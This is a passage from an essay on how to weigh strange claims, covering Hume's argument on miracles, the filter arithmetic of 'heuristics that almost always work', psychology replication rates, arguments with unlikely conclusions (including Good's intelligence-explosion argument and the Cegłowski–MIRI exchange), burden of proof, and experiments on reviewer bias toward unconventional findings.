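A lottery illustrates Hume's mistake. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets, and a careless newspaper prints the correct winning number 90% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. You hold ticket 4,217 and see that number in the paper. The chance that your ticket would win was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a misprint was 1 in 10. If you follow Hume and reject the less probable of the two, you will throw your ticket away. But a misprint could have produced any of the 9,999 wrong numbers, so it would rarely have produced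 yours. The chance of your number winning and the paper printing it correctly was 9 in 100,000, while the chance of your number losing and the paper printing it by mistake was 1 in 100,000, so you should be 90% confident that you have won.

Millican therefore suggests comparing the improbability of an event with the probability that somebody would falsely report that particular event. This is a better way to judge a strange claim, and it requires knowing why people make claims like it as well as how strange the claim is.

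In the second half of his chapter, Hume argues that people enjoy surprise and wonder, so they spread marvellous stories and are eager to believe them. He compares these stories to rumours of marriage in country towns, where two young people of similar rank can't meet twice without the whole neighbourhood pairing them off. A sensible person waits for better evidence, even though a marriage isn't improbable, because the neighbours love to be first with the news. If Hume is right, a marvellous claim is doubtful both because its prior probability is low and because people are more likely to repeat it even if it is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio of their testimony.

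The second reason applies to robot uprisings, which editors like to put in headlines, but not to every strange claim. A technician who reluctantly reports an odd reading, knowing it will mean a week of extra work, has no reason to invent it, and it makes a dull story. Her report deserves more weight than a ghost story, even if the reading is just as improbable.

### A filter that is nearly always right

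Much of the weirdness heuristic's appeal is that it saves the time all this weighing takes. Hume defended this shortcut too. In Saragossa, local people showed the French cardinal de Retz a cathedral doorkeeper who had supposedly regrown a missing leg by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The canons of the church and the whole town vouched for the story. The cardinal didn't believe it, and Hume praised him for seeing that he could reject it without finding out how the deception worked, which a visitor could hardly have done anyway.

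Someone who reasons like the cardinal is using strangeness as a filter, which can work well. Suppose people hear 1,000 strange claims, of which 10 are true, and they dismiss 95% of the false claims and half of the true ones. They then dismiss about 940 false claims and 5 true ones, so more than 99% of their dismissals are right. A critic who checked 100 of these dismissals at random would more likely than not find no mistakes.

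Yet these people have rejected half of the true claims. Their record looks excellent mainly because so few of the claims were true. Someone who dismissed all 1,000 without listening would be right 99% of the time and make only 10 mistakes, compared with about 55 for the people who used the filter, but would never discover anything. Of the 55 or so claims that pass through the filter, 5 are true, or one in eleven, compared with one in a hundred at the start. A filter is useful because it raises this proportion, and the percentage of correct dismissals barely reflects that improvement.

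Scott Alexander (2022) illustrates the problem in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* with a security guard at a shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Whenever the guard hears a noise he checks, and it is always the wind. If he adopts the rule that every noise is the wind and stops checking, he will almost certainly be right every night, perhaps for his whole career. But the owner could then replace him with a rock that has the rule written on it. The owner pays a guard for the one night when the rule is wrong, and a guard who never checks would be no more use that night than the rock.

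In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it easy to see why everybody wants a rock. Anyone who only wants an answer that is almost always right can often get one with no effort. But the rule may become less reliable once people depend on it, since burglars would presumably notice a shop whose guard never gets up.

Alexander adds that experts who privately use the same rule can make it look better supported than it is. If ten specialists each declare a strange claim false, the public will assume that each of them has examined it. But if they have all only applied the rule that such claims are always false, their agreement gives the public no more evidence than the rule itself does.

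### Surprising findings in psychology

The numbers in the filter example are invented. There are some real numbers from psychology, where researchers have repeated many published experiments and can check whether surprising findings replicate less often.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if they would get one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If a study would detect a real effect 80% of the time, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%). A hypothesis that had an even chance of being true beforehand now has a 94% chance. One that started at 1 in 20 has only a 46% chance, and one that started at 1 in 1,000 is still below 2%. Studies of all three hypotheses could have used the same methods, and used them well, so readers can doubt the strangest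 result without implying that the research behind it was worse.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the largest early test. The collaboration's members repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could and usually enough participants to detect the original effect. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were on average half as large.

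The researchers also had ratings of how surprising each original result was. More surprising results replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was almost the same when the replication teams judged for themselves whether the finding had replicated. Surprise predicted replication slightly less well than the strength of the original statistical evidence, which had a correlation of about 0.33 with success. But it predicted replication much better than the original team's experience and expertise, which had almost no relationship with the outcome.

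A correlation of −0.24 is weak. If the studies were divided into a more surprising half and a less surprising half, with a correlation of this size between a study's half and whether it replicates, about 48% of the less surprising findings would replicate, compared with about 24% of the more surprising ones. Someone who learned that a finding was in the surprising half should therefore cut the odds that it will replicate by a little under half. Surprise is some evidence against a finding, but far too weak to justify dismissing a study on that basis alone.

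Surprise may not cause the difference. Findings in cognitive psychology, which covers subjects such as memory and attention, replicated about half the time, and those in social and personality psychology only about a quarter. If the social findings were also more surprising, some of the correlation could come from other differences between the two fields, such as how they design experiments.

A failed replication also doesn't prove that a finding was false, because the second study can be wrong too. The Open Science Collaboration used several measures of success. By one, 36% of the effects reached significance again, and by another, 47% of the original effects were within the replication's margin of error. Reviewers and editors had also already accepted all of these findings for publication. Psychologists' strangest ideas may never have reached a journal, so the results can't show how well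 strangeness works as a filter on those.

One of the best-known failures comes from outside this set. A 2012 article in *Science* reported that people who looked at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* rated their belief in God 20 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than people who looked at a statue of a discus thrower. The magazine *The Psychologist* points out that this was unlikely because most people hold their religious views firmly. After other researchers failed to reproduce the effect, the study's lead author said that "in hindsight, our study was outright silly".

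Here common sense was a better guide than a significant result in a leading journal. Most readers know many people who have seen statues, but nobody whose faith fell by a fifth after looking at one. That is a lot of evidence, even though nobody collected it in a laboratory, and a good reason to give the claim a low prior probability. The size of the effect was also a reason for doubt, since a small or moderate influence would have been easier to believe.

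Still, it is easy to call a study silly once it has failed. People who know the outcome tend to remember the strange findings that failed and forget the ones that held up. The surprise ratings are better evidence than such anecdotes because they cover successes as well as failures, and they support a much more modest conclusion.

### When to check anyway

As Sandberg argued, even an unlikely claim can be worth checking. It is worth checking when the probability that it is true, multiplied by the value of finding that out, outweighs the effort of checking.

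Suppose it costs £100 to find out for certain whether one of the 1,000 strange claims is true. Checking the 55 or so claims that passed through the filter costs about £5,500 and uncovers 5 truths, at £1,100 each. Checking the 945 dismissed claims costs about £94,500 and also uncovers 5 truths, at £18,900 each. If a true claim is worth £500, nobody should check anything. If it is worth £10,000, people should check the claims that pass and ignore the rest, so the weirdness heuristic works as intended. If it is worth £1 million, they should check everything, including the dismissed claims, even though almost all of those are false.

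The cost of checking matters as much as the stakes. If someone finds a way to check a claim for £10, finding each truth among the dismissed claims costs only £1,890, which is worthwhile even when each truth is worth £10,000. Checking is also easy for the security guard. A robbery is very unlikely on any given night, but he only has to put down his crossword and walk to the door.

Checking a claim usually takes less effort and carries less risk than acting on it. A nursing home that moved its frail residents after every rumour of a flood would probably do more harm than good, but it could reasonably telephone the weather service each time. It is sensible to refuse to evacuate on a rumour alone, but someone who won't even make the call because floods are rare is behaving like the rock.

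Physicists make the same distinction. They have observed an enormous number of protons and have never confirmed that one decayed. They have still spent a great deal of money on experiments to detect proton decay, which they would have no reason to do if they treated this record as proof, as Hume sometimes seems to recommend. They don't have to expect the next proton to decay, as long as they think it might and that the discovery would be important enough to justify the cost.

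A false claim can still be worth checking. Hume gives the example of Alexander, a religious impostor who started out in Paphlagonia, in what is now northern Turkey, among people Hume considered especially gullible. Educated people elsewhere laughed at his claims but didn't learn the facts that would have refuted them. His cult reached Rome, where the emperor Marcus Aurelius relied on its prophecies for the success of a military expedition. The writer Lucian happened to pass through Paphlagonia and exposed the fraud, but Hume remarks that impostors don't always meet someone who will expose them.

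This is hard to reconcile with Hume's advice elsewhere in the chapter that sensible people should reject the miracles of any new religion without further examination. That is probably the right policy for a single reader with other things to do. But if everyone follows it, nobody investigates, and the opportunity may not last. Hume noticed that learned people usually consider a new religion too trivial to bother with, and that by the time they want to expose it, the witnesses are dead and the records are gone.

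## Why a sound-looking argument for a strange conclusion may not persuade

Someone who hears a rumour of a flood can check it with the weather service, but has no similar way to check a claim about an intelligence explosion. Good's argument for one has several steps about machines and engineering that each sound reasonable, but its conclusion sounds mad. People who defend such conclusions usually ask others to judge the argument on its merits. This is hard for listeners who know little about the subject, because they won't find a mistake even if there is one.

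Rejecting the conclusion anyway looks like a refusal to think. It is often reasonable, though, and some simple arithmetic shows why.

### Agreeing with every step

If an argument has five independent steps and a listener thinks each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The listener can find every step likely and still think the argument probably fails. At 95% per step, the chance rises to 77%, and at 99% it rises to 95%.

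This calculation is easy to abuse. A critic can make almost any argument look weak by splitting it into ten steps and giving each 80%, which gives the conclusion only about an 11% chance. But smaller steps should get higher probabilities. If someone splits an 80% step into two equally doubtful halves, each half should get about 89%.

The steps may also not be independent. If five steps are each 80% likely to be true, and are either all true or all false, the chance that all five are true is 80%. The chance can also be zero. For example, if exactly one of five equally likely suspects committed a burglary, each is 80% likely to be innocent, but they can't all be innocent.

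The 33% is the chance that all five steps work, but even if one fails, the conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

### Moore's hands

The philosopher G. E. Moore reasoned like the detective in answering sceptics, who used plausible premises to argue that nobody can know whether a world exists outside the mind. He was more certain that he had hands than that all their premises were true, so he concluded that at least one premise was false, even if he couldn't say which.

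Marsh (2017), in *On the Socratic Injunction to Follow the Argument Where It Leads*, gives the example of a student who can't refute Zeno's argument that nothing moves. She still believes in motion and concludes that something is wrong with the argument. Probability theory supports her. If premises entail a conclusion, they can't all be true with a higher probability than the conclusion has. So if she gives "nothing moves" one chance in a million, she can't give Zeno's premises a better chance of all being true.

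The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that a person can know an argument is misleading without finding its flaw. A familiar piece of algebra seems to prove that 1 equals 2 by using a disguised division by zero. Many people who don't notice the division still know that the proof is wrong.

However, mistaken people can give the same reply. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a man who hears about evolution and says that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to think about. Like the student with Zeno, he is surer that the conclusion is false than that the biologists' premises are all true. His reply has the same form as hers, so any difference must lie in what makes each of them so sure.

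Marsh retells an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Suppose that eyewitnesses, DNA and all the other public evidence indicate that you committed a murder this morning, but you clearly remember hiking in the woods at the time. You can't explain the evidence, yet Plantinga thinks you can still reasonably believe that you are innocent. This seems right, because your memory is evidence that the jury doesn't have. You probably wouldn't remember hiking if you had committed the murder.

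The man who rejects evolution has no such evidence. He has never seen one species turn into another, but that takes far longer than a lifetime, so he wouldn't have seen it even if evolution were true, and he would feel just as sure either way.

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, proposes a similar standard in *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011). He suggests that following an argument involves "a kind of modalized reasonableness", which means roughly that a person's beliefs are reasonable now and would also have been reasonable if the evidence had been different. The innocent hiker meets this standard, but a man who would call evolution absurd whatever biologists found does not meet it.

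Suppose someone is more confident that machines won't far surpass us than that Good's reasoning is right. They have never seen a machine do it, but they wouldn't have seen one if an intelligence explosion were still twenty years away. Their experience therefore supports their view much less than Moore's experience of his hands supported his. If they have other reasons for doubt, such as a known obstacle or a history of failed forecasts, those reasons need examining, and the feeling of certainty adds little.

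Philosophers don't agree that Moore's reply defeats the sceptic. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's 2005 case against scepticism fails. Pickavance starts from an old puzzle called the problem of the criterion. People need a test to tell which of their beliefs count as knowledge, but they need to know some examples already to choose a good test. Moore starts with an example, his belief that he has hands, and a sceptic can refuse to grant that it counts as knowledge.

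Marsh is more concerned about how far people stretch the reply. The atheist philosopher William Rowe argued from the existence of evil that there is no God, and then offered believers the quick reply that God exists, so one of his premises must be false. Marsh thinks philosophers of religion should avoid this kind of reply until somebody defends it better, and he gives the same advice to secular critics of religion.

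One critic he mentions is Huw Price, who later co-founded the Cambridge centre. In a 2007 book review, Price declined to engage with a philosopher's arguments about God, comparing theology to "an ancient intellectual cuckoo that would be better simply starved". He may have had good reasons, but he was dismissing theologians in roughly the way he later asked others not to dismiss people who worry about intelligent machines.

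### How much trust an argument deserves

A listener doesn't have to choose between accepting an argument completely and ignoring it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the cases in between. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is how probable the event is if the argument is sound. P(A) is how much the listener trusts the argument. P(X | not A), the background probability, is how probable the event is if the argument is unsound.

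Suppose a strange event is 90% likely if an argument for it is sound, and 1% likely otherwise. A listener who gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound arrives at a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7, or about 28%, for the event. A listener who gives the argument only a 5% chance of being sound arrives at about 5%. They disagree only about how likely the argument is to be sound, so repeating it won't help.

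How much a listener should trust a convincing argument depends on how easily bad arguments convince her. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 strange conclusions have a sound argument behind them. A careful listener finds all 10 sound arguments convincing, but would also fall for bad arguments for 23 of the other conclusions. Of the 33 arguments that convince her, 10 are sound, so she should give a convincing argument about a 30% chance of being sound. That chance falls to 5% for someone who would fall for 190 bad arguments, and to 1% for someone who would fall for all 990, the same as before hearing the argument.

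Two people can hear the same argument, find it equally convincing and reasonably reach different conclusions. Giving an argument a 30% chance of being sound isn't an insult, since fewer than half of the published findings that the Open Science Collaboration tested held up.

Ord and colleagues designed the formula for the opposite situation, in which experts argue that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

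Arguments that look sound have serious flaws often enough to matter. A study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

Ord and colleagues also examined a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. It used about 30 steps to estimate the risk of one kind of disaster at below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

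The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth or the Moon. If they had, nobody would be around to notice. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. When they corrected the mistake, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion still held.

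The formula therefore counts against overconfidence on both sides. It lowers the probability from a frightening argument towards the background probability and raises the probability from a very reassuring one towards it. A person who says that an intelligence explosion is impossible is also relying on an argument, however short, and that argument could be wrong too.

Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that their own method is mistaken. This reader should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million, because the 10% chance that the method is right accounts for nearly all of the revised probability.

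### Learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay he later reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, when he was young. He found the book obviously correct, then read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too. When he read the replies to the rebuttals, he changed his mind again.

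Alexander escaped the cycle by reading other cranks, not by finding better arguments about Velikovsky. These cranks were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a wave from a meteor strike all at once. If four incompatible theories all seem practically proven, at least three are false, so at most a quarter of the theories that seemed proven are true. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

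He calls this epistemic learned helplessness. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, as they do to the listener who would fall for all 990 bad arguments, then a convincing argument gives him no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

Alexander goes too far when he adds that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a persuasive crank is right, since he could keep the probability low without lowering it to zero. But he applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere.

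According to Alexander, most people refuse to let anybody convince them of something that sounds weird. He thinks they need this policy more widely than he does, because politicians, dishonest salesmen and charming suitors could otherwise talk them into anything. He considers it a sensible defence, but notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. The policy preserves people's starting opinions, whether true or false.

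Medicine offers a way around this. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and then complain almost immediately that 50 to 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. If the second complaint is true, doctors are right to ignore most of the new studies. But other researchers repeat the work and specialist bodies review the results, so a true claim can eventually reach even a doctor who never judges the original argument.

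Learned helplessness works best when experts have a way to find out that they are wrong. A person who defers to archaeologists relies on people who have studied the evidence for decades and could discover their mistakes. Researchers can study parts of Good's argument, such as how well machines do AI research, but they can't run many intelligence explosions and compare the results. Someone who waits for that kind of proof may get it too late for it to be useful.

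Alexander was glad that most people learn to distrust convincing arguments, and also that some never do. He thought those few were more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they could discover that something basic is wrong.

### Judging an idea by its believers

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used Alexander's essay to argue against the singularity in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb. Cegłowski also considered himself easy to persuade. In his twenties, he listened to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Scenarios about superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, gave him the same feeling.

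He asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes what he calls the inside view examines their arguments and, after an hour, finds them irrefutable. Someone who takes the outside view notices that the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult, however good their arguments are.

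Cegłowski raised about as many objections to the content of the idea as to its believers. His objections to the believers are a rare attempt to explain why someone might reject the idea without answering the argument for it. He says that believers invoke stakes so enormous that no other work seems to matter, and that they accept other odd ideas, including tiny all-purpose machines and the conquest of the galaxy. In his view, they have built something like a religion, with a godlike machine, an urgent need for money and four routes to immortality. He also thinks some of them have begun to behave like the scheming machines they imagine.

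The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost their money. The better way to predict whether an aeroplane will fly is to study physics and engineering. MIRI's other example is Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat is often said to have saved a billion lives. If he had predicted this, a critic could have objected that almost nobody in history could truthfully say the same. That objection would have applied equally to Borlaug and to a fantasist.

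MIRI proposes that a good objection is more likely to succeed against false claims than against true ones. Pointing out that the speaker is a clown doesn't help, because a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 looks as silly as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Showing that a claim implies 0 = 1 does help, because this works only against the second clown.

Some of Cegłowski's arguments fail this test. If believers in superintelligence are power-hungry or tiresome, that is a reason to watch them, but machines could still be dangerous. As MIRI says, nobody would set nuclear security spending by whether they admired the temperament of Leó Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb. Anders Sandberg would call this kind of objection social silliness.

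The comparison with religion is a better argument. If an idea offers immortality and a part in saving the world, people's belief in it is weaker evidence that it is true, for the same reason that Hume distrusted marvellous stories. But this can only weaken the evidence for the claim. In the earlier example, a listener who puts no trust in the believers' arguments returns to the background probability of 1%. The probability doesn't fall further, because an idea's appeal isn't evidence that it is false. Cegłowski would need a separate argument to show that the background probability is low.

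MIRI accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person's claim, but holds that this matters much less after a listener has heard the person's arguments. That is true if the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones. Anyone who can judge an aeroplane design needn't ask whether the Wright brothers seemed sensible. But Cegłowski was talking about people who can't judge the arguments, and for them the speaker's character and track record may be most of the evidence available. The Borlaug example has the same weakness. A stranger who claims that he will save a billion lives is almost certainly wrong, and it is reasonable to think so until someone competent has examined his wheat.

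MIRI also answered Cegłowski with an outside argument of its own, listing respected scientists who took the subject seriously, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The list doesn't show that they are right, but it is useful because it makes the idea look much less like a cult's belief.

Cegłowski's complaint that believers multiply "enormous numbers" by "tiny probabilities" raises a different problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The name comes from an imaginary mugger who promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth your wallet. If this reasoning worked, anyone could justify any demand by inventing large enough stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should treat warnings of disaster, replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

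A sceptic may put very little trust in those claimed probabilities, but low trust doesn't automatically make the resulting probability tiny. The listener who put only 5% trust in an argument for a 90% probability still ended up with a probability of about 5%, and a 5% chance of disaster is worth taking seriously even without counting trillions of future people. The result is minute only if the listener has both very little trust in the argument and a very low background probability.

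### Who has to prove what

People often settle such disputes by putting the burden of proof on whoever makes the strange claim. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is a mistake in the case of superintelligence. He compares the hypothesis that people won't be able to build a superintelligent machine by 2100, except by extreme luck, with the hypothesis that they will, if technological progress continues. One of these must be true, and he doesn't find it obvious in advance which is more likely.

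Two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg agreed with him that superintelligence is possible in principle. But he says they dismissed all the evidence that it might come this century as showing a "mere logical possibility". He thinks they were misapplying Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Seeing any number of white swans can't prove that all swans are white, but seeing a single black swan disproves it. His colleagues treated a superintelligent machine as the black swan and assumed that nobody could build one until somebody did.

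Häggström points out that an equally stubborn opponent could reverse this argument. If superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle, perhaps a mathematical proof that no method could find a suitable design without trying an astronomical number of them. Until someone shows what the obstacle is, the opponent could insist that superintelligence is coming. Häggström doesn't recommend this view, but thinks it is no more arbitrary than the one it reverses.

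Neither side should win by default, but treating the hypotheses fairly doesn't mean giving each of them a probability of 50%. If the date were 2030 instead of 2100, the second hypothesis would obviously be less likely. We can account for that by assigning it a lower probability, but not by using a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who starts with a low or high probability should be able to say what it is based on.

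One of the colleagues sarcastically compared the danger to the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had made a detailed case for the collider's safety, but his colleague was relying on a hunch.

Ord and colleagues describe three arguments in the physicists' case that black holes made by the collider would not be dangerous. Several theories imply that such black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and similar black holes created by cosmic rays would already have posed the same danger. If that is also wrong, any black hole that could swallow the Earth quickly would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before there was any danger. Ord and colleagues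 still wanted more work on the remaining risk, but the physicists had given specific reasons for rejecting the idea instead of just calling it crazy.

The colleague also asked whether people have to calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before saying other things are more pressing. They obviously don't have to, and they couldn't do it if they tried.

### Where to stop

Writing about Neom, the enormous Saudi building, Alexander argued that every chain of reasoning ends at some premise that a person accepts because doubting it seems absurd. He thinks writers should stop at the first point their audience agrees with. A joke is enough if every reader already thinks Neom is a silly idea, but the writer should give an argument if half of them think it could work.

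He worried that readers might start with a vague impression that Neom is absurd, see that he agreed, and count his opinion as further evidence, although he had only reported the same impression. So he felt obliged not to exaggerate how much thought he had put into his opinion.

This rule doesn't help someone who is thinking alone. For that case, Alexander offers what he calls parts of "a mediocre answer" on Astral Codex Ten. Besides keeping track of predictions, he suggests asking why a claim has come up at all. If you idly wonder whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can forget about it, because you had no reason to pick that number. You would have a reason to consider it if a newspaper had printed it as the winning lottery number. Neom deserves some thought only because the Saudi government says it will build it, so anyone who calls it absurd has to explain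 why a government would waste $500 billion. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him.

He admits that he dislikes this method, because it explains why people might hold a belief without showing that the belief is false. Cegłowski's comparison of superintelligence to a religion has the same limit. The king's megalomania would explain why he announced Neom even if it couldn't work, but the reason to think it can't work is still the cost of a building as long as Ireland.

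Alexander also recommends occasionally checking something in depth even when you are certain of it. One person who does this will nearly always waste their time, but a large group might not. If 1,000 people share the same 1,000 certainties and each investigates one at random, there is a 63% chance that somebody will check any particular one. With 3,000 people, the chance is 95%. If one of the certainties is false, somebody will probably find out. They will then have to convince everyone else, who will hear a persuasive argument for a conclusion that sounds absurd, so Alexander also thinks people should be willing to look again when someone they trust asks them to.

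## How reviewers and reputations affect strange claims in science

Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor usually asks reviewers who specialize in the subject whether it is good enough. Funding bodies do the same with research proposals. Reviewers know the field and have the details in front of them, so they shouldn't need to judge a claim by how it sounds.

Several researchers have tested whether a study's result or topic affects how reviewers judge it. They write two versions of an imaginary study, with the same method but a different result or topic, and give each version to different experts. If the marks differ by more than chance would explain, the method can't be the reason.

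### The same method with a different conclusion

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences, and then researchers who disagreed about extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom about 74 (38%) replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom about 39 (30%) replied. They read about an experiment in which one person tries to send an image to another by telepathy. Koehler varied whether the telepathy seemed to work and how good the method was, such as whether the judges knew which image was the right one.

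Both groups gave higher marks to studies that supported their views. The sceptics did this somewhat more than the parapsychologists, but the difference was only marginally significant. The sceptics' written comments still took method into account, criticising the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, whereas the parapsychologists were equally critical of both.

Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, gave 711 psychologists a short summary of a study that tried to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol and going to parties. The summary had 12 versions. The predictions came from either horoscopes or the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and they either worked or failed. The method was good, middling or poor, with 187 participants when it was good and 27 when it was poor.

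In the versions where the main predictions failed, they reached statistical significance for 2 of the 40 behaviours, the average number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. In the other versions, they did so for 15. The psychologists tended to rate a study's quality higher when its result matched their expectations, so they rated a study of astrology higher if it found no effect.

Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000), in *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, deceived 398 reviewers into thinking they were judging a real paper. The fake paper reported a trial of an appetite suppressant, which was hydroxycitrate in one version and homeopathic sulphur in the other. Garrow edited a nutrition journal and used its letterhead. Geoff Watts reported in Times Higher Education that the researchers also invented an institute in Vienna and used the names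 of real scientists in the city with the initials changed. One reviewer telephoned because his colleagues had received what looked like the same paper with slight differences, but nobody else seems to have noticed.

The odds that a reviewer would rate the paper as important were about three times as high for the conventional drug as for the homeopathic remedy. Only 141 replies were usable, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 8. On a 100-point scale, the median rating was 67 for the drug and 57 for the remedy. Garrow told Watts he was surprised the gap was so small, and thought a well-run trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of being accepted by an orthodox journal.

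The reviewers also scored eight separate aspects of the paper, including the method and the discussion, and none of these scores differed significantly between the versions. Koehler similarly found that scientists' beliefs affected their general verdicts more than their answers to specific questions, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Experts seem to judge the parts of a strange study fairly but still rate the study as a whole lower.

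### Is this bias?

Watts suggested that the reviewers had looked for specific faults, found none and followed a "gut dislike". But they may also have been using their knowledge. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to The Scientist, Green complained that the experiment ignored whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional treatment to work. Homeopaths often dilute a substance until hardly any of it is left, and a reviewer who knows this has good reason to doubt that the treatment suppresses appetite.

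A surprising result can be a reason to doubt the method. Suppose that one in ten well-written papers hides a serious flaw, and that flawed studies give a positive result half the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Sound studies give a positive result 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A reviewer who thinks a hypothesis about personality is 90% likely to be true should put the chance of a hidden flaw at about 7% after a positive result. For a hypothesis about astrology with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a flaw should be about 52%. The two papers may describe identical methods, but sound studies of astrology rarely give positive results, so a larger share of the positive results comes from flawed studies.

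Koehler similarly showed that Bayes' rule could justify the behaviour of the scientists he studied, although he also gave arguments against letting scientists judge evidence this way.

One good argument against judging a paper's methods by its result is that it can make people count the same doubt twice. Imagine an editor who already finds astrology very improbable. A reviewer tells her that the methods of an astrology paper look weak, but he has only inferred this from the result and hasn't found a fault. If she takes his comment as a new reason to reject the paper, she is counting her own doubt again. The reviewer should have said that the methods looked sound but that he still didn't believe the conclusion. She could then decide how much weight to give the prior probability.

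Prior probability also doesn't explain everything reviewers do. The Resch scale ran from "trivial even if true" to a major contribution to knowledge. If homeopathic sulphur suppressed appetite, chemists and doctors would have to rethink a great deal, so the homeopathic paper should have scored higher if the scale was taken literally. The reviewers presumably confused how important the finding would be with how likely it was.

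Experts treat results differently even when neither one is strange. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a trial, identical except that one found a difference and the other found none. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with the positive finding, gave its method higher marks, and found fewer errors in it. It is sensible to search a doubtful paper harder for mistakes, but if reviewers relax when they like a result, they will miss mistakes in the papers that other people are most likely to trust.

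People's preferences also affect how they judge research. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 participants, who judged research on political questions. Some rated a study's quality before learning its result, and others rated it afterwards. Compared with the first group's ratings, the second group's were biased by what participants already believed and, separately, by what they wanted to be true. The participants were political partisans rather than scientists, but the design suggests a simple remedy for reviewers, who could rate a paper's method before seeing its result and only then say how surprising they find the result.

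Researchers with strange claims would benefit from knowing in advance how much evidence they need. Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, argues that sceptics demand a special standard for extrasensory perception but don't make clear what it is. One proposal he discusses is to use Bayes' rule with explicit assumptions. A sceptic who states a prior probability for telepathy in advance also settles how strong the evidence must be, and can't raise the standard after seeing the results.

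### Do reviewers punish new ideas?

Experiments with imaginary papers can test only a few topics, so researchers have also measured how novel real proposals and manuscripts are.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with an American medical school that was offering grants for research on diseases of the hormone system. The school received 150 short proposals. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 scientists at the school, who gave 2,130 scores in total, each from 1 to 10. The scientists didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

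To measure novelty, they hired a librarian to label each proposal with standard medical keywords, and counted what fraction of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles. The most novel proposals received lower scores. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores, so the scientists didn't simply prefer the most familiar proposals.

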